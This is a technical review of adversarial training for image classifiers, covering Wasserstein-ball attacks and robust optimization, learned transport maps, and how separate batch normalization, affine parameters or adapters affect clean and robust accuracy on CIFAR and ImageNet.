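A budget at p = 1 may also allow attacks that no classifier could withstand. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are only 0.212 apart, less than a move of 80/255 (0.314). The attacker could move one of these images onto the other and keep its old label, and no classifier could then classify both correctly. Such pairs are rare, but a large drop at p = 1 still doesn't by itself show that a better classifier exists.

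### How models trained at a fixed radius perform

Le and colleagues tested 18 networks from RobustBench at p = 1, 2 and ∞, with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. Earlier attacks produced one altered version of each image and moved all of the image's mass there. Le and colleagues separate the choice of points from the choice of how much mass to move:

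1. From each correctly classified image, step towards several of the most likely wrong classes until the network's answer changes.
2. Repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one, to find an error closer to the original image.
3. Solve a linear program that divides each image's mass among its candidate points, so as to maximize the misclassified share within the W_p budget.

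The search in the first step makes at most 16 moves of size ε/4, so on the CIFAR datasets it never changes an image by more than 32/255. It may miss the nearest error, so the accuracies it gives are upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy. Le and colleagues also ran the linear program on points from other attacks. The lowest accuracies for five of the networks were as follows.

| Network | Clean | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
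|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 73.85% | 39.43% | below 14.70% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The CIFAR-100 WideResNet had 14.70% accuracy on points from the minimum-margin attack, an existing method. At p = 2, the new search lowered accuracy more than that attack on 17 of the 18 networks, and both attacks reduced the remaining network to 0%. The new search reduced the mean accuracy of the four CIFAR-100 networks to 9.08%.

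Part of the drop comes from the stronger attack rather than the larger ball. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at p = 2, accuracy was 46.71% under an earlier Wasserstein attack that moves each image to a single point, and 25.19% under the new method.

The ranking of networks can also change with p. One CIFAR-10 network scored 65.84% at p = ∞, behind at least five others, but at p = 2 it scored 40.76%, second only to the WideResNet-94-16. Robust accuracy at a fixed radius is the share of images whose nearest error lies beyond ε, while accuracy at finite p also depends on how far beyond ε those errors lie.

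Training minimizes a loss, while these tests count errors, and the two measures can favor different classifiers. Consider two classifiers on a two-class problem. The first gives the correct class a probability of 51% at every point an attacker can reach, so it makes no errors, and its worst-case cross-entropy loss is 0.67. Under attack, the second gives the correct class a probability of 49% on nine-tenths of the images and almost 100% on the rest. Distributionally robust optimization would choose the second because its loss is only 0.64, even though the attack fools it on 90% of the images.

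Le and colleagues prove that this can happen at every p, including p = ∞, and that the gap in robust accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100 points. A loss always ranks classifiers by robust accuracy only if it takes one value for correct answers and a higher one for errors (plus, possibly, a constant for each label). Such losses have no useful gradient. The proof allows arbitrary classifiers, but the disagreement also occurs in practice. When they compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks, one had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy loss than the ResNet-18 at all three values of p.

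### Charging the attacker for distance

A W_p constraint with finite p ties all the images together, because budget spent on one is no longer available for the others. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this by replacing the budget with a price. Their training objective is

minimize over θ: E_P[ φ_γ(θ; x, y) ]

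φ_γ(θ; x, y) = max over x′ of ( L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² )

The attacker may move an input any distance but incurs a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance. A higher γ keeps the attacked inputs closer to the clean ones. With γ fixed, the attacker can again treat each image separately.

A duality theorem connects the price to the ball. For any budget ρ on the average squared distance,

max over Q with W_2(P, Q)² ≤ ρ of E_Q[ L ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + E_P[ φ_γ ] )

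Half of this is easy to prove. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss at any point x′ is at most φ_γ(θ; x, y) + γ‖x′ − x‖². For a Q in the ball, we average this inequality over the coupling of P and Q that minimizes the average squared distance. That distance is at most ρ, so the expected loss under Q is at most E_P[φ_γ] + γρ for any γ. The other half is that, with the best choice of γ, this bound equals the largest expected loss over the ball.

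The training algorithm resembles PGD training, with a pull towards the clean input in place of the projection:

1. Draw a clean example (x, y).
2. Starting from x, take gradient steps that raise L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖². Sinha and colleagues use 15.
3. Hold x′ fixed and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss at x′.

At the attacker's best point x′, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the distance penalty, so x′ − x equals the loss gradient at x′ divided by 2γ. The attacker therefore moves images farther where the loss is steeper, which automatically divides the budget unevenly among them. The trainer learns the size of the budget only afterwards, by averaging the squared distances. Bai and colleagues object that a given γ may suit some budget but not be close to the best choice for the one the trainer intended.

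The method's guarantees require a smooth loss. Let S be the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, which limits how quickly the slope can change. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most S, while the charge makes the attacker's objective curve downwards at a rate of 2γ. If γ is greater than S/2, the charge wins everywhere. The attacker's objective then has a single peak, and gradient ascent reaches it quickly. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ S, because they allow other costs that curve less.)

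Under this condition, Sinha and colleagues prove two results that ordinary adversarial training lacks. First, training converges to a stationary point of the objective, with the average squared gradient shrinking in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. If the attacker finds the peak only approximately, the error this adds doesn't grow during training. Second, they derive a certificate that bounds the worst expected loss over the ball of any budget ρ around the true distribution. With high probability, this loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ on the training sample, plus a term of order 1/√n for n training examples. They acknowledge that this last term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it when they plot the certificate.

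Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, don't meet the condition for any γ, since their slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of such a network is NP-hard, and they use a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit. With the γ they chose for MNIST, the attacker's objective had a single peak for 98% of training images. All the networks they compared had at least 99% clean accuracy. Against imperceptible attacks, their network did as well as or better than networks trained with fast-gradient and PGD attacks, but it did worse against large attacks. They note that with a small γ, which permits large moves, their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

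For larger networks, a penalty γ large enough to secure the guarantee may allow almost no attack. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, point out that even upper bounds on the ordinary Lipschitz constant reach about a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and that S, which depends on second derivatives, is generally at least as hard to bound. The formula for x′ − x implies that when γ is greater than S/2, every move is shorter than the size of the loss gradient divided by S. If S is huge, the attacked inputs stay close to the clean ones and training differs little from ordinary training. A useful attacker needs a much smaller γ, but the objective then has many peaks.

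### Fine-tuning against uneven attacks

Bai and colleagues keep the W_2 budget and solve the attacker's problem approximately, for small ε. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss at a clean image, and suppose the attacker moves every pixel of that image by s(x) in the direction of the gradient's sign. The loss rises by about s(x)·‖g(x)‖₁. The attacker therefore wants to maximize the average of s(x)·‖g(x)‖₁ while keeping the average of s(x)² at or below ε². The solution is

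s(x) = ε · ‖g(x)‖₁ / Υ, where Υ = √( E_P[ ‖g(x)‖₁² ] )

An image with twice the typical slope moves twice as far. This uneven attack raises the average loss by about εΥ, whereas moving every pixel of every image by ε raises it by ε times the mean of ‖g(x)‖₁, which is at most εΥ. The uneven attack therefore has a larger advantage when the slope varies more from image to image.

Their training method is a version of TRADES in which the W_2 attack repeats such steps 20 times. The attacker's loss is flat on misclassified images, so the attack uses none of its budget on them. Since Υ depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update, Bai and colleagues re-estimate it for each batch from a random tenth of the data.

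They used the method to fine-tune five robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for up to 20 passes over the original training images. The table gives accuracies before and after, with attacks at ε = 8/255.

| Network's earlier training data | Clean | p = ∞ | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (the original TRADES network) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 only (a more recent network) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
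| Extra real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

In all five networks, accuracy at p = 2 rose and clean accuracy fell. The two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 images also improved at p = ∞, while the other three got worse. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the small original dataset caused this decline, and that training from scratch on a combined objective might avoid it.

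The gains at p = 2 are less certain than the table suggests, because Bai and colleagues measured them with the same kind of 20-step attack they used in training. For the fourth network before fine-tuning, they report 53.16% accuracy under attack, but Le and colleagues' search reduced the same network's accuracy to 35.17%. A gain of 4.86 points against the weaker attack may not hold against the stronger one.

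### Learned transport maps

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues return to the price formulation and ask how to attack well when γ is small and the objective has many peaks. They treat the attack as one map T that sends each clean input to its attacked version. The best such map has a property called cyclical monotonicity, which means that no reassignment of the attacked points among the clean inputs lowers the total squared distance. If some reassignment did, the attacker could produce the same attacked points for a smaller charge, so the original map was not the best. (With an infinite cost for changing labels, the reassignment has to stay within a class.)

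Running gradient ascent separately from each clean input can break this rule. In a two-dimensional example, two inputs climb to different peaks, and swapping their destinations would shorten the total distance. The attack therefore moves the inputs farther than necessary, and the model trains on a weaker attack than that total distance allows.

They propose two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient ascent with a reassignment step that matches each clean input to the attacked point in the batch with the highest loss after subtracting the transport penalty. The second trains a neural network to produce the map. The network's architecture makes the map the gradient of a convex function, and by a theorem of convex analysis, all such maps are cyclically monotone.

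Their CIFAR-10 experiments use ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 0.5. The fourth column of the table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Corrupted images | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 93.12% | 0.20% | 81.92% | not given |
| Fixed radius | 90.05% | 50.26% | 79.89% | 659 |
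| Price, separate gradient ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 79.20% | 1,320 |
| Price, unconstrained network map | 89.46% | 44.27% | 77.26% | 11,051 |
| Price, ascent with reassignment | 91.39% | 54.47% | 83.23% | 3,612 |
| Price, gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.77% | 4,037 |

Only the two new methods, which enforce monotonicity, raised clean and robust accuracy together, although each took more than five times as long as fixed-radius training. Using the transport penalty with separate gradient ascent instead of a learned map did slightly worse than a fixed radius under AutoAttack. Learning the map with an unconstrained network gave the lowest robust accuracy of the five adversarial methods.

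It is less clear why monotonicity helps. A monotone map need not be a strong attack. For example, the map that leaves every input unchanged is monotone. The convex network also has to move the whole dataset with one smooth rule, which may regularize training as well as produce better attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to build the most robust network possible, and they left out the additional regularization that leading methods use, so their comparison doesn't show how much the maps would add to the best existing networks.

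### The distance between a sample and its population

Wasserstein distance also appears in the theory of adversarial training as a measure of sampling error, which exists even without an attack. The trainer has only a sample from P, represented by the distribution P_n, which puts a mass of 1/n on each of n training examples. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* bounds generalization error using the W_1 distance between P_n and P, which depends on the number of examples and the dimension of the data. The attack's shift is at most ε regardless of the number of examples.

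The sampling distance, which is W_1 between a sample and its population, shrinks slowly in high dimensions. In d dimensions, with d greater than 2, it typically falls in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. If d is 26, doubling n reduces the distance by less than 3%. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the training sample to the attacked population is at most the sampling distance plus ε, so a ball of radius ε around the training images need not contain the attacked test distribution.

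The main results of *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* are central limit theorems for the adversarial risk measured on a sample. Under suitable conditions, the fluctuations of this risk around its expected value approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. The analysis allows any measurable classifier, so it describes the statistical difficulty of the task rather than the behavior of a particular neural network.

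In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training against a Wasserstein ball still suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises late in training while robust training error keeps falling. They attribute this largely to sampling error. To account for both adversarial perturbations and sampling error, they use two distances. The attacker first moves the training images within a Wasserstein budget, then changes how much each image counts, within a budget on the KL divergence.

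In practice, an attack first alters each image in a batch. A solver then chooses weights p_i that maximize the weighted loss, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from equal weights to the p_i. Each resulting p_i is proportional to 1/(η − L_i), where L_i is the loss on image i and η is larger than every loss. Images with higher loss get more weight, as if the true population contained a larger share of them than the sample does.

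Liu and colleagues prove that this reweighted training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the adversarial loss on new data if training uses a slightly larger radius than the test attack. But the proof requires a KL budget greater than m·log(4/δ)/n, where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible examples and n is the number of training examples. They argue that m is manageable because CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26. Even so, covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 takes 67 million ℓ∞ balls of radius 1/4. With 50,000 training images, the KL budget would have to exceed 3,700, and it would have to be even larger for the much smaller balls the theorem requires. The experiments use a budget of 0.1, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

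The table shows how a ResNet-18 performed on CIFAR-10 over 200 passes, under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius (PGD) | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| Wasserstein | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| Wasserstein with KL reweighting | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |

Reweighting more than halved the late decline, from 7.75 points with PGD to 3.36, and gave the highest final accuracy. However, its best accuracy during training was the lowest of the three. With early stopping on a validation set, ordinary PGD training would do about a point better and, judging by the final figures, would also keep 1.5 points more clean accuracy. Raising the KL budget to 0.2 reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%.

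## Mixed batches and batch normalization

Hybrid training adds clean images back to the training data to try to recover clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille found that this cut robust accuracy by almost half. They attributed the drop to batch normalization, a standard layer in image classifiers that computes averages over each batch of images. Later experiments suggest that the parameters these layers learn matter more than the averages they compute, though the averages still have some effect.

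### How batch normalization works

Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears in different parts of the image. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, set out what batch normalization does to a channel during training:

1. Compute the mean μ and the variance σ² of the channel's values over the batch.
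2. Subtract μ from each value and divide by σ. (In practice, a tiny constant added to σ² prevents division by zero.)
3. Multiply the result by a scale γ and add an offset β.
4. Move a running average of μ, and another of σ², slightly towards the values for this batch.

The output for a value x is therefore

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

At test time the layer uses the running averages in place of μ and σ², so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

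Batch normalization computes its normalization statistics, the mean and variance, from the data. Its affine parameters, the scale and offset, are learned by gradient descent along with the network's other weights. A network with separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images has one set of statistics and affine parameters for each type of image.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25. After normalization with these statistics, the clean values average about −0.45 and the attacked values about 0.45. If each group were normalized with its own statistics, both would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

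Mismatched statistics can lower accuracy even without mixed batches. Awais and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network's test images with PGD at a radius of 0.02, then replaced the network's running averages with statistics from the attacked test batch. Accuracy under attack rose from 23.1% to 46.6% without any change to the learned parameters. On clean images, using the test batch's statistics lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. Replacing the statistics changes the network, so if the attack was aimed at the original version, part of the gain may come from the attack not being designed for the changed one. The method also needs a large batch of test images, which isn't always available.

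### Clean images and robust accuracy on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier, with ε = 16/255 and 30 PGD steps per image. They used targeted attacks, which push the network toward one of the 1,000 classes, chosen at random for each image. Targeted attacks are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong answer, so the paper's figures aren't comparable with AutoAttack results. They tested each network with attacks of up to 2,000 steps.

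| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, shared batch normalization | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial-only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Hybrid, separate layers (adversarial set) | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| Hybrid, group normalization | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

The network trained with ordinary hybrid training has the highest clean accuracy of the four, and the highest robust accuracy against a ten-step attack. That robustness advantage disappears as the attack gets longer. Its accuracy is still falling between 500 and 2,000 steps, from 26.6% to 20.9%, while the other three networks lose at most half a percentage point.

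The results also depend on the number of attack steps used in training. When the training attack used five steps instead of 30, hybrid training gave no robustness against the 2,000-step attack, while adversarial-only training still gave 35.9%.

Xie and Yuille also removed the clean images gradually, keeping all the attacked ones. Accuracy under the longest attack fell slightly to 20.3% when they removed 20% of the clean images, then fell to 15.3% when they removed 40%. It rose to 29.1% at 60%, 32.1% at 80%, and 39.2% with no clean images left. Accuracy on clean images fell at every stage.

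### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed the two-domain hypothesis, which holds that clean and attacked images come from different domains and that a single set of statistics can't properly normalize a mixture of them. They cited earlier work in which classifiers learned to tell attacked images from clean ones, and other work in which attacked images produced noisier features.

One way to avoid mixed statistics is to put clean and attacked images in separate batches, each with its own normalization layers, while sharing all the convolutional filters. Using the layers for attacked images, a network trained this way came within a percentage point of the accuracy of adversarial-only training under the longest attack. Using the layers for clean images, it reached 79.3% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% for conventional training.

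The other was group normalization, which computes the mean and variance within each image, over groups of channels. It nearly matched the robustness of adversarial-only training, and its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher. Because it uses only one set of normalization layers, a single network achieves both results.

Xie and Yuille plotted the running means and variances of 20 random channels in the network with separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images. These statistics clearly differed between the two, and were usually larger for the attacked images.

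Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its normalization layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead kept filters learned from clean images and retrained the normalization layers on attacked ones, the network had 0% robust accuracy. Filters learned from attacked images are therefore useful on clean images too, but retraining the normalization layers alone can't make filters learned from clean images robust.

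Xie and Yuille also suspected that their network was too small to represent both domains. They trained deeper networks on attacked images alone, using the running averages in place of batch statistics for the last ten passes through the data. Switching to running averages had already raised the 152-layer network's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. Robust accuracy rose further to 44.6% with 338 layers and 46.7% with 638 layers. In conventional training, going from 152 to 338 layers added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy, and further depth added little. These experiments show that training on attacked images benefits more from depth. They provide less evidence about mixtures, because the adversarial training used no clean images.

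Separate normalization is an obvious choice when datasets differ greatly. *UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026), for example, uses it to train one network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and colour photographs. The need for it is less obvious with a photograph and its attacked version, which look the same to a person. Xie and Yuille noted that ordinary hybrid training could still produce robust networks on ImageNet at ε = 8/255, and that others had found the same on smaller datasets. They suggested that the domains of clean and adversarial images are closer together in those cases.

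### Using attacked images to raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used separate layers to improve clean accuracy instead of robustness. Their method, AdvProp, treats attacked images as extra training data. For each batch it does the following:

1. Attack the clean images, running the network with an auxiliary set of batch normalization layers.
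2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers, and on the attacked images with the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and take one gradient step on the weights.

AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers after training. On ImageNet, it raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then one of the most accurate classifiers, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It also raised the accuracy of four ResNets by 0.4 to 0.8 points, whereas hybrid training with shared layers lowered their accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points. These experiments used a radius of only 4/255.

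The benefit of separate layers shrank as networks grew. Compared with hybrid training on shared layers, AdvProp added 0.9 points for the smallest EfficientNet but only 0.1 for B7. Xie and colleagues suggested that larger networks learn a common representation of both domains. As a check, they classified clean images with the auxiliary layers, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the smallest network and 1.9 in B7. They interpreted this drop as a measure of the mismatch between the distributions, but the auxiliary layers have their own affine parameters as well as their own statistics, so either could cause the drop.

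The best perturbation radius also depended on network size. The smallest network had its highest clean accuracy, 77.6%, at a radius of 1/255, and fell to 77.1% at 4/255. The larger B7 improved from 85.0% to 85.2% as the radius increased from 1/255 to 4/255. AdvProp's gains were much larger on photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions than on ordinary test images.

### When nobody knows which layers an image needs

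AdvProp can discard one set of layers because it aims only for clean accuracy. A classifier that has to handle both clean and attacked images needs both sets, but at test time nobody knows which kind an incoming image is. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore removes normalization altogether. Its method, NoFrost, applies hybrid training to a normalizer-free ResNet, an existing design that standardizes the weights instead of the features.

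One alternative is to run each image through both sets of layers and take a weighted average of the class scores. Wang and colleagues compared NoFrost with this approach using ResNet-26 on ImageNet, attacking at ε = 8/255 with AutoAttack's version of PGD that uses cross-entropy loss. The clean layers alone gave 69.71% clean accuracy and no robustness. With nine-tenths of the weight on the adversarial layers, clean accuracy was 57.08% and robust accuracy was 6.27%. NoFrost, which doesn't require choosing between layers, reached 70.13% clean accuracy and 6.34% robust accuracy.

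With the larger ResNet-50, NoFrost had 74.06% clean accuracy, compared with 59.28% for hybrid training with shared batch normalization and 76.06% for conventional training. Under a shortened AutoAttack using two versions of PGD, its accuracy was 9.36%, compared with 6.23% for shared batch normalization.

The advantage in clean accuracy depends partly on an unusually weak baseline. Shared batch normalization lowered clean accuracy by almost 17 points in this experiment. The drop was only 3.2 points for ResNet-50 at half the radius in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and less than one point for ResNet-152 at twice the radius in Xie and Yuille's. NoFrost's robustness also looks better under weaker attacks. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 22.45% (the abstract gives 23.56%), more than twice the AutoAttack figure. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) likewise caution in *Revisiting adapters with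 adversarial training* that removing batch normalization weakens robustness against stronger attacks.

One comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that most of NoFrost's gain comes from something other than avoiding mixed statistics, although they explained their results by the two-domain hypothesis. Instance normalization computes its statistics separately for each image and channel, so it can't mix clean and attacked images. Replacing batch normalization with it raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-26 from 52.65% to 56.78%, while NoFrost reached 70.13%.

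### Statistics or affine parameters

Separate batch normalization layers give clean and attacked images their own normalization statistics and their own learned scale and shift parameters. Xie and Yuille attributed the benefit to the statistics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested the two components separately, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They weighted clean and attacked images equally in the loss and used ten PGD steps in training.

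The first experiment normalized attacked images with the mean and variance of clean images, and vice versa. Robustness barely changed, which suggests that it does not depend on accurate statistics for each domain. At ε = 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 22.40%, compared with 22.51% when each domain used its own statistics, though clean accuracy fell by about two points. With one batch normalization layer shared by both domains, AutoAttack accuracy was 0.48%. Adversarial-only training also worked about as well as usual when clean images supplied the statistics.

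Next, they separated the statistics but shared the affine parameters, and also tried the reverse. In the table below, "adversarial" and "clean" indicate which copy of the separated statistics or parameters the network used at test time.

| What is separate | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
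| Both (adversarial) | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 31.67% | 23.14% |
| Both (clean) | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 94.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Affine parameters (adversarial) | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 30.89% | 23.43% |
| Statistics (adversarial) | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 21.92% | 10.64% |
| Statistics (clean) | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 1.08% | 0.00% |

(Zhang and colleagues print two AutoAttack figures for fully separate layers at 16/255. The 23.14% here comes from their table comparing statistics with affine parameters. Their tables on crossed statistics, separate final layers and output matching give 22.51%, which is the figure used here for those comparisons.)

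Separate affine parameters gave almost all the robustness of fully separate batch normalization layers at perturbation radii of 8/255 and 16/255. Separate statistics did nearly as well at 8/255 but gave less than half the robustness of fully separate layers at 16/255.

The formula for batch normalization helps explain why affine parameters are enough. Once the running averages are fixed, the layer computes a straight line in x:

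(γ/σ) · x + (β − γμ/σ)

If clean and adversarial inputs share normalization statistics but have separate γ and β, training can produce any pair of lines relating a channel's input to its output that fully separate batch normalization layers could. If they share γ and β but have separate statistics, the data determine how the two lines differ, so the network has little control over the difference.

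Rebuffi and colleagues had already reached a similar result on ImageNet with ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255. A network with shared batch normalization lost almost all its robustness by the end of training. Using separate scales and offsets but shared statistics matched fully separate layers, at over 34% robust accuracy. That comparison is slightly confounded because the adversarial branch used accumulated statistics throughout training instead of those of the current batch. Their tests with group normalization and layer normalization (which normalizes each image over all its channels) avoid this problem because neither method uses batch statistics. Both methods matched the robustness of separate batch normalization layers when they had two sets of scales and offsets, but ended far below it with one set.

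### The confound in the earlier plot

Xie and Yuille's plot appeared to show that clean and attacked images have very different statistics. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier layers had applied separate affine parameters to each kind of image. Those parameters change the features that reach later layers, so the plot combined their effect with that of the images.

To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran clean and adversarial images through the same affine parameters and recomputed the statistics. The means and variances were then very close. When they ran the same images through different affine parameters, the gap was large. Most of the difference in the original plot therefore came from the parameters.

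The choice of affine parameters also determined robustness at test time. At ε = 8/255, the adversarial affine parameters gave 46.19% accuracy under AutoAttack with statistics from attacked images, and 46.55% with statistics recomputed from clean images. The clean affine parameters gave almost no robustness with either set of statistics. Accuracy fell to 9.16% when Zhang and colleagues combined the adversarial affine parameters with the clean branch's original statistics. Those statistics described features from a network with different parameters, so the result doesn't show that clean images caused the drop.

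Zhang and colleagues then compared attacks with random noise. They took a conventionally trained ResNet-18, changed its inputs by up to 16/255, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the clean and changed feature statistics. The distance was about the same for attacks as for noise, but noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. This is consistent with the L·ε bound, which allows two changes of equal size to have very different effects on the loss.

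However, two distributions with similar means and variances can still differ. In the linear example, the attack moves the positive and negative classes in opposite directions. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean doesn't change, even when every prediction becomes wrong. Batch normalization averages over classes, so its statistics can miss the shift that causes these errors. Zhang and colleagues' measurements weaken the claim that the two domains have incompatible statistics, but P and P_adv can still differ in ways that affect classification.

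### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree

With one shared layer, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 49.75% under ten-step PGD and 7.03% under AutoAttack, both at a radius of 8/255. So for at least 42.7% of the test images, AutoAttack found an adversarial example and PGD did not.

PGD can get stuck among correctly classified points when the loss surface is hard to optimize, as it did on some of the defenses that Croce and Hein tested. AutoAttack also uses other losses and a gradient-free search, which can still find misclassified points nearby.

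Hybrid training may encourage loss surfaces on which PGD misses high-loss points. Training computes its attacks with ten-step PGD, so the network can lower its loss on attacked images either by becoming stable throughout the perturbation radius, which usually lowers clean accuracy, or by making high-loss points hard for PGD to find, which need not. The clean half of the loss favours the second option because it rewards clean accuracy, which adversarial-only training does not reward separately.

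This explanation is an inference, but it fits several results. At 16/255, the network with one shared layer kept 93.70% clean accuracy, close to that of a conventional network, and had almost no robustness under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille's hybrid network resisted short attacks but not long ones, and was much weaker when trained with fewer attack steps.

The gap also casts doubt on the exceptions Xie and Yuille noted. They reported that shared batch normalization could stay robust at smaller radii, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it seems robust only against PGD. Group normalization worked for Xie and Yuille but not for Rebuffi and colleagues, who offer a similar explanation. They say their untargeted attack was stronger and exposed failures that Xie and Yuille's targeted attack had missed.

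### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues proposed that hybrid training trains one network for two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness. On this view, separate normalization layers help because they give each task some parameters of its own, though those parameters could be elsewhere in the network.

In a test of this, clean and attacked images shared a single set of batch normalization layers but had separate final layers, which turn the features into class scores. At 16/255, the adversarial final layer reached 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 60.72% on clean images. The clean final layer reached 1.30% under AutoAttack and 91.43% on clean images. The pattern is the same as with separate normalization, but the adversarial layer's robustness is six points below the 22.51% reached there.

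Rebuffi and colleagues needed even fewer separate parameters. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. It also processes a learned classification token alongside the patch tokens. In their version, the final classifier takes only the patch tokens as input, so the classification token affects the prediction by changing how the network processes them. They trained one classification token for clean images and another for attacked ones. They use the term "adapter" for a small set of parameters that adapts a shared network in this way.

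The table gives their ImageNet results under 40-step PGD at ε = 4/255. Networks with adapters use the clean set for clean accuracy and the adversarial set for robust accuracy.

| Training | Separate parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | none | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial-only | none | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Hybrid, all weights shared | none | 82.37% | 0% |
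| Hybrid, separate scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63% | 50.02% |
| Hybrid, separate classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 49.87% |

The extra token adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the network's 86 million parameters, and it reproduces AdvProp's gain in clean accuracy without batch normalization. Reducing the weight on clean images from 0.5 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy to 83.76% and robust accuracy to 52.19%. Under a stronger test that combined AutoAttack with another attack, robust accuracy was 49.55%, against 54.15% for adversarial-only training, so sharing weights still reduces robustness somewhat. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why so few parameters make such a difference.

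Rebuffi and colleagues also avoid having to choose between the two tokens at test time by taking a weighted average of them, which gives a single network between the two modes with no extra computation. As the weight on the clean token grows, clean accuracy rises smoothly and robustness falls. Averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks doesn't work, and an equal average had a clean accuracy of 0.14%. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gives a slightly better balance between clean accuracy and robustness than averaging the tokens, but takes twice the computation.

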